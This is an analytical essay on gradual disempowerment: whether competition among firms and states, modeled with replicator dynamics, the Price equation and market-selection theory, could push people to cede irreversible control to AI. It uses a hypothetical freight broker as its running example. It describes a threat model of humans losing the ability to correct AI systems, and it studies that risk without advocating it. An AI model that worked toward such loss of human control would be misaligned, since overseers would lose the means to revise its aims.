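# Competition among firms and states as the optimizer in gradual disempowerment

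## What gradual disempowerment is and what it means to call competition the optimizer

Gradual disempowerment is a scenario in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, and in the end irreversibly, because AI replaces them in the work and decisions that all three depend on. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, contrast this with the more familiar scenario of a sudden AI takeover. A version of their paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The scenario requires only that individuals and institutions follow their local incentives, and that these favour handing more over to AI. No AI system has to seek power or deceive anyone.

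Irreversibility is part of the definition, since people often delegate decisions without harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic failure modes, places the danger at the point where people permanently lose the means to revise objectives, rules and authority. Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people's share of economic decisions shrinks, though they may stay rich or even grow richer. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run activity outbids them for land, energy and raw materials.

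Suppose, for example, that a freight company owns no trucks. When a manufacturer asks it to move a load, it quotes a price, then buys space on someone else's truck for less. Its profit is the difference, so its most important decisions are about pricing and purchasing, and its managers must decide how much of each to hand to AI. Real companies face the same choice. The large American freight broker C.H. Robinson (2026) reported in March that it uses hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) in its operations, including for pricing, matching freight to trucks and securing capacity.

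### Why institutions serve people now

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for the degree to which any system, whether an economy or an AI model, gives people what they want. They think today's institutions are fairly well aligned, but that nothing guarantees this. Part of the alignment comes from explicit control, which people exercise through voting, choosing what to buy, striking, boycotting and donating. The rest is implicit and exists because institutions cannot run without human labour and thought.

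The implicit part is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy without it. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of income has stayed near 60% for over a century. People have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work, so production tends to follow what they want. States also depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Even a dictatorship needs people in its security services, and they might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue, as a case where governments depend less on their people and are less constrained by them.

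Customers exert explicit control over the freight company by leaving, and regulators do so by fining it. Implicit alignment comes from people like a purchasing clerk who knows the drivers and won't book one into a schedule that leaves no time for sleep. The company may have no rule against such schedules, in which case replacing the clerk also removes the restraint, unless someone thinks to write it down.

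The argument has four more claims. First, as institutions rely less on people, both kinds of alignment weaken together, since someone without a wage also has less to spend and less to withhold. Second, where an institution already rewards harmful outcomes, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Third, problems in one area spread to others, because a company can use its economic power to influence politics and culture. Fourth, if alignment fails in several areas at once, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes.

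Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would push people to go along with gradual disempowerment: "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." They expect AI to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and resources, so that a company with strict human oversight falls behind one that cedes substantial control. They expect states to face the same pressure from other states in defence, economic development and regulation. They also quote an earlier version of the argument, from 2023, by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which companies automate to move faster and then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals close sooner. A freight company that takes an hour to answer would lose loads to one that takes seconds, particularly if the customer's buying is also automated.

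*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes much the same process as a series of small, apparently sensible decisions that each save time or money. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) says he thinks the original paper assumes, without stating it, that owners will let AI systems act autonomously because that is more efficient, and that owners who insist on direct control will lose to those who do not. This assumption matters because it answers an objection, which Mowshowitz attributes to the economist Tyler Cowen, that people will control AI systems because they own them.

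### A structural threat model

An account of this kind is a structural threat model, meaning that it attributes the danger to incentives and interactions among many actors. It does not require a malicious system or a person who misuses one. The idea goes back at least to *Thinking About Risks From AI*, in which Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents left too much out. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm and on one agent who could have behaved differently. The structural view starts from situations where changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the risk.

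Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. More capable engineers might have helped, but they would have been under the same pressure. The freight company's manager faces similar pressure. If she refuses to let AI set prices, and the argument about competition is right, she loses loads to a rival that allows it, and the industry ends up roughly as it would have if she had agreed.

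### Handing over the doing and handing over the deciding

That manager can delegate tasks or authority. When she delegates tasks, she hands over the work but keeps the decisions with people. Slides that C.H. Robinson (2026) prepared in May describe an arrangement like this, in which an account team sets and maintains a pricing strategy, an AI agent emails the customer a quote within 32 seconds, and the team gives feedback. If she delegated authority, the AI would choose the strategy itself, including what margin to accept and which customers are not worth keeping.

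Many arrangements fall between the two. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, treat some assignment of authority and responsibility as part of any delegation, and describe a range that ends with agents free to pursue sub-goals without explicit checks or permission. Authority can also move without anyone announcing it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, borrows a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. Formal authority is the official right to decide, while real authority belongs to whoever controls the information and the initiative. Suppose the freight company's AI shortlists three carriers each morning and a purchasing manager approves one. The manager keeps formal authority, but if she has no time to look beyond the shortlist, she has lost most of the real authority, even though the organization chart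 hasn't changed.

### Models that learn and models that do not

A frozen model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers its developer sets in training, do not change during use. In October 2026 Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed language models as "largely static". According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), this means an agent that resolves a difficult request today starts from zero when the request comes back tomorrow. For example, a frozen purchasing agent does not learn from a carrier's failure to turn up.

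Learning on the job is lasting improvement of a deployed system from its own work, and it does not require changing the weights. The experiment in *Learning on the Job* kept the model frozen and attached an external memory, which distilled each episode into written rules that the model could look up later. Success rates rose as the memory filled, first with Mistral Large and again with Claude Sonnet 5, while the versions without the memory stayed flat. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives the general form. At stage *n*, a learner has parameters θₙ and a persistent state sₙ, such as a store of notes, and uses its experience eₙ to update either or both. Freezing the model fixes θ but leaves s free to change, so a system with a frozen model can still learn on the job.

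Developers do the retraining. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, describes a loop in which operators log what happened in deployment, and developers look for gaps, update the model offline, validate it and only then replace version k with version k+1. In the freight company's case, a software vendor would gather a year of accepted and rejected quotes, during which the deployed pricing model would not improve, and sell a better model the next spring.

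### What kind of optimizer a market is

"Optimizer" here means any process that reliably pushes outcomes toward a high score on some measure, whether or not anyone intends it. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski argued that the word lumps together two kinds of process. A selection process produces candidates, scores them, and moves on to better ones, as an algorithm does when it tries many settings of a neural network. A control process steers as it goes. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has only one flight, so it must use its sensors to correct course along the way, and each move changes what it can do next. A thermostat is a very simple controller.

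Under this division, a market is a selection process whose candidates are themselves controllers. Firms try different ways of doing business, profit is their score, and those that score badly shrink or close. From the inside, the freight company has only one history, and its managers watch margins and customer numbers and adjust. If they adopt AI pricing because they lost three customers to a rival that has it, they are steering, and this can happen without any firm failing. Change in an industry is competitive selection when it comes from some firms growing or surviving more than others, and adaptation within organizations when it comes from existing firms changing what they do. Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes the two as nested, where a slow outer process such as bankruptcy constrains a fast but possibly misguided inner one such as a firm's planning.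 Dan Hendrycks has made a related argument in which the candidates are AI models rather than firms.

Competition only partly fits Demski's category of selection. In his standard case, an option's quality does not depend on what the process tried before, and only the final output matters. But a freight company's profit depends heavily on which rivals are still in business, and each trial is a real firm with real employees, so the trials matter too. Demski noticed a similar problem with natural selection, which he considered an obvious case of selection even though it acts on the world as it runs, as control does.

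His account also shows what must be true for the claim about competition to hold. A single round of rejection is a filter with limited power to optimize, and natural selection is far stronger because it repeats. If a bad year closes the freight companies that delegated least, and the survivors then drift back to their old habits, the market has filtered only once and changed little. "Reliably" adds the condition that surviving firms should score higher than a random draw from the firms that started.

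Competition among firms and states selects for profit or survival, not for preserving or removing human influence. If that influence falls, it is because keeping it costs money.

### The five premises

Kulveit and colleagues do not present their case as a deduction. As an argument about selection among organizations, it needs five premises.

1. Variation: organizations delegate to different degrees. One freight company lets AI set its prices, another has staff approve each quote that the AI drafts, and a third still works by telephone.
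2. Advantage: delegating more pays. The first company wins more loads or buys truck space more cheaply, and comes out ahead even after it has paid for the AI's mistakes.
3. Transmission: the habit lasts and spreads. The company still delegates next year, takes the practice into new branches, and finds rivals copying it.
4. No counterforce: nothing reverses the trend. No regulator insists that a person approve prices, no insurer withdraws cover, and customers do not leave in numbers that matter.
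5. Loss of influence: what the company delegates is human control. Staff, owners and customers lose the practical ability to change what the AI is aiming at.

The first three premises imply that delegation tends to rise across the industry. The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, gives the exact amount of such a rise that is due to selection. The fourth premise lets the rise continue. It also ties the freight industry to politics, because companies that gain from delegation can spend some of the gain lobbying against rules that would limit it. Without the fifth premise, the outcome could be a highly automated freight industry that people still direct, and the researcher Tom Davidson has raised objections to this part of the argument.

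Gradual disempowerment also requires the premises to hold beyond a single industry. They must hold widely enough across markets, states and culture that people cannot use their influence in one area to regain it in another.

### A modest conclusion and a strong one

None of the five premises requires a model that learns. Suppose every freight company rents the same frozen model, with no memory attached, and the companies differ only in how much they let it decide. If the model is good enough to make delegation profitable, the companies that delegate more can still outgrow the others, changing the industry without any change in the model. The modest conclusion is that disempowerment can happen with frozen models.

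The strong conclusion, that learning by models is irrelevant to the risk, is harder to establish, because something can happen without a given cause and still be much more likely with it. People who have never smoked get lung cancer, for example, but smoking makes it much more likely. Learning might change the size of the advantage in the second premise, for example if a purchasing agent that remembers every carrier pulls further ahead with each load. It might also affect the fifth premise, if the agent's memory becomes the only record of how the company buys and nobody on the staff could take the job back.

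Kulveit and colleagues' scenario assumes that AI capabilities keep improving incrementally, and developers deliver much of that improvement by training new versions. Their argument therefore extends more easily to a world where models never learn on the job but developers keep retraining them than to one where retraining also stops.

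## How competition can change a population whose members never learn

Suppose three freight companies of equal size rent the same frozen model. The first lets the model make 20% of its decisions, the second 50% and the third 80%, and none of them ever changes its policy. Suppose also that delegating more wins more loads, so over a year the first company stays the same size, the second grows by 5% and the third by 10%. The industry then leaves a larger share of its decisions to AI than it did a year earlier, because the company that delegates most now carries a larger share of the freight.

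### The replicator rule

A formula from evolutionary biology, the replicator rule, gives the size of this shift. It uses each company's share of the industry's business and its growth factor, which is its size at the end of the period divided by its size at the start:

new share = old share × growth factor ÷ average growth factor

The average weights each company by its old share. Dividing by it keeps the shares adding up to 100%. It also means a company's share changes only if the company grows faster or slower than average. The second company grows by 5%, but so does the industry, so its share stays the same.

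| Company | Decisions delegated | Growth factor | Old share | New share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 20% | 1.00 | 33.3% | 31.7% |
| Second | 50% | 1.05 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Third | 80% | 1.10 | 33.3% | 34.9% |

Average delegation, weighted by share, rises from 50% to about 50.95%. If the growth factors stay the same, it reaches about 67% after 20 years. It can approach 80%, the most that any company delegates, but can't pass that unless a company tries delegating more.

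The growth factors would probably change. Quick automated quotes win more loads while rivals are slow than they do once everyone is quick. The replicator rule can include this effect by letting a type's growth factor depend on the mix of types in the population. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) does this for individual people, who either avoid AI, use it to complement their skills or use it as a substitute for them. In its model, both kinds of AI user become more common relative to people who avoid it. But a population of complementers cannot keep substituters from spreading, so the type that does best at first may not last.

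### The parallel with Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule tells a person how to revise the probabilities of several hypotheses after seeing evidence. To get a hypothesis's new probability, she multiplies its old probability by the probability it gave to the evidence, then divides by the average probability that all the hypotheses gave to the evidence, weighted by their old probabilities. This is the same formula as the replicator rule. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (Harper, 2009) matches the two term by term. Old shares correspond to prior probabilities, growth factors to the probabilities that the hypotheses gave to the evidence, and new shares to the revised probabilities. If a statistician thinks three hypotheses are equally likely, then sees evidence to which they gave probabilities in the ratio 100 to 105 to 110, her revised probabilities are 31.7%, 33.3% and 34.9%.

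A Bayesian's hypotheses stay the same, and only the weight she gives them changes. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, describes Bayesian updating as natural selection without any source of new variation. If she starts with only wrong hypotheses, she will therefore settle on a wrong one, much as the freight industry gets stuck below 80%.

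Harper treats Bayes' rule as a special case of the replicator rule. The probability that a hypothesis gives to evidence does not depend on the other hypotheses' weights, whereas a company's growth often depends on its rivals. People disagree about how literally to take the parallel. *Universal Darwinism As a Process of Bayesian Inference* argues that natural selection really is inference, but concedes that the biologist Steven Frank, whose mathematics it builds on, does not endorse that reading. The argument about delegation requires only that the two rules share the same arithmetic.

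### Markets as learners

Betting markets show the parallel clearly. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012), Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock studied a market in a contract that pays $1 if some event happens. Every trader has a fixed belief about the event's probability and follows the Kelly rule, staking the fraction of their wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. A trader who believes the probability is p when the price is m stakes a fraction (p − m) ÷ (1 − m). Traders who think the price is too high bet against the event.

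The price that balances these bets is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. If the event happens, each trader's wealth changes by a factor of p ÷ m, which is the replicator rule again. For example, if two equally rich traders put the probability at 80% and 40%, the price is 60 cents. If the event happens, the first trader then has two thirds of the money and the second has one third, so the price in the next round is about 67 cents. The market's forecast has moved in the right direction, although neither trader has changed her mind.

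Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 such traders, who started with equal wealth and random beliefs and bet on an event with a true probability of 50%. Over 150 rounds, the price closely followed how often the event had happened so far. The researchers also measured forecasts by log loss, which is larger the less probability a forecaster gave to what happened. They proved that the market's total loss exceeds the best trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's starting share of the wealth. This holds for any sequence of events, even one that an adversary picks. With 100 equally rich traders, the limit is about 4.6, however long the market runs. Cautious betting weakens the effect of competition. When the traders staked only a fifth of the Kelly amount, wealth after 150 rounds was still spread much more evenly than Bayes' rule would have left it.

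The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley reached a similar result for markets in financial assets. In *The Market Organism* (2006), they modeled traders who do not learn and concluded that "The market is a Bayesian learner." Their main example has the same limit as the freight industry. Prices converge to the belief of the most accurate trader, so if every trader is wrong, prices stay wrong. Prices can be more accurate than this when traders also learn. In *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, traders learn naively from prices, and the prices become more accurate than the most accurate trader.

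### What markets select for

In *The Market Organism*, a patient trader with somewhat wrong beliefs can outlast an impatient one whose beliefs are right. Each trader has a survival index, which is the logarithm of her discount factor (a measure of patience) minus the distance of her beliefs from the truth. Any trader whose index is below the highest eventually loses everything.

Even with equal patience, accuracy wins reliably only under certain conditions, one of which is that markets are complete, meaning that people can trade on every possible outcome. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that complete markets favour accurate beliefs, other things being equal, but that incomplete markets may not. Their survey *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008) describes how this can happen when overoptimistic traders push up the price of an asset. Traders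 with correct beliefs respond by saving less, which is sensible for them but shrinks their share of the wealth until it is negligible. The survey also describes a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which firms that maximize the expected value of their dividends almost surely fail in the end, while firms following other rules have a chance of lasting forever.

This matters for the second premise, that delegating more pays. Suppose the owners of the third freight company are too optimistic about AI. They reinvest every dollar and attract equally optimistic investors, so their company outgrows a rival that makes slightly better decisions but pays out its profits. Companies in the industry would then delegate more on average, even though delegation did not pay. A rise in market share is therefore weak evidence that a company's way of making decisions is good.

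Doing nearly as well as the best may not be enough to survive either. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) measures investors by their regret, the gap between the growth they achieved and the growth of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. An investor survives only if her regret stays within some constant of every competitor's. If the difference grows without limit, even very slowly, her share of the wealth goes to zero. A small disadvantage is therefore enough to eliminate her if it lasts, but the theorem doesn't limit how long that takes.

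### How long a takeover takes

For a freight industry, time is the main difficulty. Suppose there are only two kinds of company, those that delegate a lot and those that delegate little, and that the first kind grows faster by a constant s a year. The ratio between their shares then grows exponentially at rate s. Going from 10% of the industry to 90% takes the ratio from 1:9 to 9:1, an 81-fold increase, so

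takeover time = ln(81) ÷ s ≈ 4.39 ÷ s

The takeover lasts about 220 years with an advantage of 2 percentage points a year, about 88 years with 5 points, and about 22 years with 20 points. A new practice usually starts from less than 10%, and starting from 1% adds 48 years in the 5-point case. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds the same pattern in a model of selection among types of AI. Selection there can take many human generations if the favoured type starts rare or has only a small advantage, but it can go faster because many generations of AI fit into one human generation. This does not apply to freight companies, although bankruptcies would speed up the takeover, since a company that closes has a growth factor of zero.

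An advantage of 2 points would have to last longer than public railways have existed. Companies would change their policies many times in that period, so a formula that assumes they never change can only be part of the explanation.

### The Price equation

George Price published a more general formula in 1970, which lets the members of a population change. For each company i, let qᵢ be its starting share, zᵢ the percentage of decisions it delegates, and wᵢ its relative growth, meaning its growth factor divided by the average. Let Δzᵢ be the change in its own delegation over the period. The Price equation is

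change in average delegation = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

where Cov is the covariance and E the average, both weighted by starting share.

At the end of the period, company i has a share of qᵢwᵢ and delegates zᵢ + Δzᵢ, so the new average delegation is the sum of qᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ). Subtracting the old average, the sum of qᵢzᵢ, leaves the sum of qᵢ(wᵢ − 1)zᵢ plus the sum of qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ. Relative growth averages 1, so the first of these sums is the covariance of growth and delegation.

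That covariance is the selection term. In the example, the first company delegates 30 points less than average, and its relative growth is 0.048 below average. The third is above average by the same amounts, and the second is average on both. Multiplying the two deviations for each company gives about 1.43, 0 and 1.43, which average to 0.95, the same answer as before.

Gardner (2020) points out in *Price's equation made clear* that the selection term also equals a slope (how steeply growth rises with delegation) times a variance (how much companies differ in delegation). The effects of the first two premises, variation and advantage, therefore multiply. If the three companies delegated 45%, 50% and 55% of decisions and the slope stayed the same, selection would add less than 0.03 points a year. Copying can also weaken selection, because the more closely companies imitate the leader, the less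 they differ.

The second term, transmission, covers changes within the companies. A change counts for more if it happens in a company that is gaining share. (Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* uses the simplest form of the equation, which omits this term.) Suppose each of the three companies raises its delegation by 5 points during the year, to 25%, 55% and 85%. The transmission term is then 5, and average delegation rises by 5.95 points. Selection accounts for 0.95 points of that rise, or about 16%.

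That 16% is an accounting result, since the equation is true by definition and can't be used to forecast. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) shows that the equation follows from the ordinary product rule for differences, and that splitting a change this way only describes it until someone adds assumptions about causes. The third company might have grown because it serves a booming port, and the covariance would be the same. The other 84% is just as ambiguous, because if the companies delegated more because they feared losing customers, competition caused that part of the change too.

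### Copying rivals and fearing them

We cannot tell from a steady trend alone which of the two terms caused it. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, showed this with three simulations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, in which songs became steadily simpler along almost identical curves. In the first, learners preferred teachers with simple songs, so selection caused the trend. In the second, they chose teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more predictable. In the third, they preferred teachers with complicated songs but forgot so much that songs became simpler anyway.

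The freight example can work like the third simulation. With the growth factors reversed, the company delegating least grows by 10% and the one delegating most does not grow, so selection lowers average delegation by 0.95 points. If every company still adds 5 points because its managers think they have to keep up, the average rises by 4.05 points. An observer who saw only the industry average could easily conclude that the market was rewarding delegation.

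Researchers can separate the two terms by running a population without rewards, which is possible in an experiment but not in the freight industry. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes such a run for AI agents whose instructions are mutated copies of an initial prompt. The instructions still vary and pass to the next generation, but better performance no longer helps an agent spread, so any trend must come from the mutations.

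The shape of an adoption curve also can't show whether cautious companies shrank or switched to AI. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) assumes that people compare payoffs with someone who made the opposite choice about AI, and are more likely to switch the more the other person's payoff exceeds their own. If they respond only weakly to this difference, and random switching is rare, the share x of people who use AI changes at a rate proportional to x(1 − x) times AI's average payoff advantage. Selection between two types gives the same expression, with the growth advantage in place of the payoff advantage. Either process can therefore produce an S-shaped rise in delegation, and only following individual companies over time would show which one occurred.

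Selection and copying can run at very different speeds, because selection can go no faster than business moves between companies, while copying depends on how often managers look at their rivals. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* makes a similar comparison. In a slow market such as housing in Ithaca, New York, people may learn from each other faster than they trade, so learning should drive most of the change. Trading is much faster in developed financial markets, so shifts in wealth should matter more there. Freight companies are probably closer to the housing market, because renting the same software as a rival takes much less time than winning its customers.

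Managers also have far more information than whether their firm survives. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a hypothetical business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt, a single yes or no for judging millions or billions of decisions. A manager at the freight company can see which quotes lost and to whom. She can also act on a threat before it arrives, by delegating because she expects rivals to do so, and they may be delegating for the same reason.

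A competitor that never changes may still change how its rivals behave. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which a few agents with fixed behaviour change how everyone else behaves. In one experiment, a small fraction of bots acting at random made human groups much better at coordinating. Similarly, a freight company with a frozen model and a fixed policy could change its industry without gaining market share, if its rivals respond to it.

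### Whether "selection" is still the right word

Gardner defines selection as the part of a change that comes from shifts in members' shares of the population, and transmission as everything else. If the members are companies, copying between them counts as transmission, even if competition is the only reason they copy. Nettle would also reserve the word "Darwinian" for cases where selection causes much of the change and it is clear who inherited from whom.

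The word could still apply if the unit were a pricing policy rather than a company. Every company that adopts the policy would then count as one of its offspring, and much of the 5-point rise would be selection among policies. Nettle considers the same change of unit for songs, treating each performance as the descendant of earlier ones, and thinks it works only as long as the lines of descent stay clear. In freight they often would not, because a manager may borrow ideas from several rivals, a consultant and a software salesman. Changing the unit also blurs the distinction between competitive selection, where customers switch companies, and adaptation within organizations, where managers change their minds.

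Selection can change an industry even if every manager is stubborn, because it only requires business to move from some firms to others. Adaptation depends on what managers believe, so it can spread a mistake through an industry within a few years, but a board, a lender or a regulator can also change those beliefs. Kulveit and colleagues are describing selection when they write that those who resist will eventually be displaced. If competitors grow a few percentage points faster each year, most of those who resist would have decades to give in before being displaced, and fear of displacement may persuade them to do so long before then.

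## Whether firms pass on their traits, and how strong market selection is

In the freight example, every company kept its policy for 20 years. Real companies change managers, merge and forget how they used to work, so an industry can lose in one year what selection gained the year before. Selection can change an industry much only if companies keep their habits long enough, or pass them on fast enough, to outweigh these losses. Economists were already arguing by the early 1950s about how well ideas from biology could explain what happens to firms.

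### Profit without anyone maximizing it

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) objected to the assumption, standard in textbooks at the time, that firms maximize profit. He argued that a manager who faces an uncertain future can't do this even if she wants to, because each of her options leads to a range of possible profits, and the ranges overlap. If one option has a higher average profit and another has a smaller risk of heavy losses, neither is the "maximum".

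Markets can select for profitable conduct whatever managers intend, because firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, so it can succeed without performing well.

Alchian imagines thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has gas stations, so soon everyone still moving is on that road. If someone then moves the gasoline to another road, a different group can drive on, so the pattern of travel changes even though no traveler has changed course.

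He applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman tells a researcher that he hasn't adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used less labour relative to capital now have lower costs than their rivals and a better chance of surviving, so the average firm uses less labour. In the freight industry, cheaper AI could raise average delegation in the same way, even if all managers truthfully said they had changed nothing.

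Firms can also survive by luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would be playing after a thousand years. A company's long life is therefore poor evidence of skill unless we know how many companies started. Likewise, a few freight companies that delegated early and got rich are poor evidence that delegating helped, because others may have done the same and closed.

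Alchian's counterpart to inheritance is imitation. Firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a conventional markup. Copying also spares managers from making decisions that would look inexcusable if they went wrong. Some firms copy imperfectly and stumble on an improvement, which others then copy. Delegation to AI could easily spread this way, since a manager who gives the software the same powers as the market leader did can defend the decision by pointing to the leader if the software loses money.

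### Penrose's reply

Edith Penrose, an economist later known for a theory of how firms grow, attacked the comparison of firms to organisms in a 1952 article, *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm*. According to Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, she argued that an analogy explains something only if there is reason to think that the two processes have enough in common. She thought firms and organisms did not, because the people who run firms act on purpose. In her view, an innovation is easy to understand as someone's attempt to make money, and calling it a chance mutation leaves it unexplained.

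She also worried that biological language made the growth of firms seem inevitable and drew attention away from human decisions and public policy. One of her examples was John D. Rockefeller's description of big business as the survival of the fittest. The same worry applies to accounts of gradual disempowerment, since readers who see competition as a law of nature may not ask which boards or legislators could change its terms. This doesn't make such accounts false, and Penrose became more sympathetic to evolutionary economics later in life.

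Her most direct challenge to Alchian was to ask where competition comes from, if not from entrepreneurs seeking profit. According to HET Website's *The Maximization Debates*, he answered in 1953 that she had confused intended profits with realized ones. Only realized profits keep a firm open, and a firm can make them without aiming to. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) quotes him as adding that his theory "stands independently of the biological analogy", which he had included because readers of a draft thought it would help. Levallois considers the argument mainly statistical, closer to the physics of large numbers of particles than to biology.

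Alchian's answer works for a single round of filtering, but a trend that builds up over decades also requires the trait to be passed on. Alchian thought this happened mostly through imitation, which is the kind of purposeful behaviour Penrose wanted economists to study, so the two were closer on this point than their exchange suggests.

Israel Kirzner raised a different problem with Alchian's argument in 1962. The argument assumes that firms succeed or fail at fixed prices, but prices result from what firms do. According to the HET Website, Kirzner concluded that the "wrong" firms may go on making profits. For example, if most freight companies made the same mistake about AI, prices might settle at a level where those companies could still make a profit.

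### Why corporations may not evolve

Yudkowsky wrote *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* in response to Perry Metzger's claim that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competing actors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky agreed that markets weed out incompetent corporations, but thought this amounted to very little selection, for three reasons.

Companies pass on their traits poorly. Much of a corporation's personality comes from a few senior people, and when it spins off a division, its chief executive can't be copied into the new company. DNA, by contrast, picks up only about one error per hundred million bases in each generation. If a company's great-great-grandchildren barely resemble it, selection that happened more than four generations ago has left little trace. Yudkowsky compares bankrupt companies to stars that explode soon after they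 form. We are less likely to see those stars, but their loss doesn't make later stars last longer, because later stars don't inherit traits from the survivors.

In the freight example, which assumed perfect inheritance, average delegation started at 50%. Selection raised it by about 0.95 points in the first year and to about 67% after 20 years, when it was still rising. Suppose instead that the industry loses a fifth of its accumulated rise each year, as managers leave and their successors go back to what they know. If selection keeps adding 0.95 points a year, the rise stops when the yearly loss equals the yearly gain, at 0.95 ÷ 0.2 = 4.75 points, and average delegation settles just below 55%.

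The second reason is that corporations have had too few generations. By Yudkowsky's figures, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population, and a complex organ needs many genes that build on one another. Even if corporations copied themselves perfectly, they would have had ten generations at most.

His third reason is that people design corporations. He measures the information in a design in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Specifying a complex feature of a company takes hundreds of bits or more. Selection has to supply all of that information in biology, where mutations are random, but in business people supply nearly all of it by thinking. Whether the company went bankrupt adds a handful of bits.

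Gwern Branwen reaches a similar conclusion in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. Corporations vary and are selected by markets, but they can't replicate. If they could, the best-run company of 50 years ago would by now have descendants in every industry. Instead, spin-offs are quite unlike their parents, acquired companies keep their old character, and large firms grow sluggish until an outsider overtakes them. Branwen thinks the average corporation is little more efficient than it was 50 years ago, apart from gains due to new technology, and that the Medici bank failed in ways a modern banker would recognize. He offers these as observations, without measurements.

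He makes the same argument about cultures, which rarely go extinct and change quickly because of fashions, neighbours and new technology. The little selection that occurs only removes bad changes, so improvements don't accumulate. Biologists call this a mutation-selection balance, and the freight industry that stalls just below 55% is a simple case of it.

If selection is this weak, something else must explain why companies work at all, and Branwen's explanation is that they plan. A market can select among bids, but somebody has to come up with them. Large retailers and technology companies plan with software that solves problems with millions of variables. Profit and loss remain a slow outside check on those plans.

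Calling competition the optimizer means something different in Branwen's account, where managers, consultants and software developers do most of the searching for profitable ways to delegate, and the market removes some of the worst methods.

### Selecting a trait that already exists

In the comments under *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, one reader accepted Yudkowsky's conditions for the evolution of complex structures but pointed out that selection can have large effects without producing such structures. For example, tiny self-replicating machines could have a separate circuit that stops them from copying themselves forever. If a single mutation breaks that circuit in one machine, its descendants multiply without limit. Selection can do this in one step because it only has to favour a type that is already present.

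"Delegate more" looks like a trait of this kind when measured in bits. Each doubling of a policy's share of the industry takes one bit of selection, so a policy that starts in 1% of the industry needs between six and seven bits to reach nearly all of it, which is roughly the handful that Yudkowsky allows. Designing software that can price freight takes far more information, but developers have already supplied it, and a manager only has to decide how much the software may do without asking.

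Bankruptcy alone would be slow to supply even those few bits. Suppose low delegators with a tenth of the industry's business close every year, and the survivors divide their customers in proportion to size. The high delegators' share then grows by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.9 a year, so it takes about 44 years to go from 1% to the whole industry. Real closures would include some high delegators, so it would take longer.

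Another exchange under the essay suggests a second problem, which is that firms may not readily copy good ideas. One commenter said that other firms will probably copy a corporation's successful idea, so nothing like reproduction is needed. Another replied that W. Edwards Deming and others tried to bring statistical quality control into American manufacturing from the 1930s to the mid-1980s. According to this commenter, few companies had adopted it even after the United States created a national quality award in 1987. The first commenter then conceded that firms copy good ideas less often than one might expect.

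The same could happen with delegation, because delegating more is much simpler than doing it well. A freight company can take a week or less to copy a rival's decision to let AI set prices. It may take years to learn which customers need a person, how to keep the price data clean and when to overrule the software. If the profit comes from knowing these things, companies that copy only the decision will gain less than they expected, and some will go back to having staff approve each quote.

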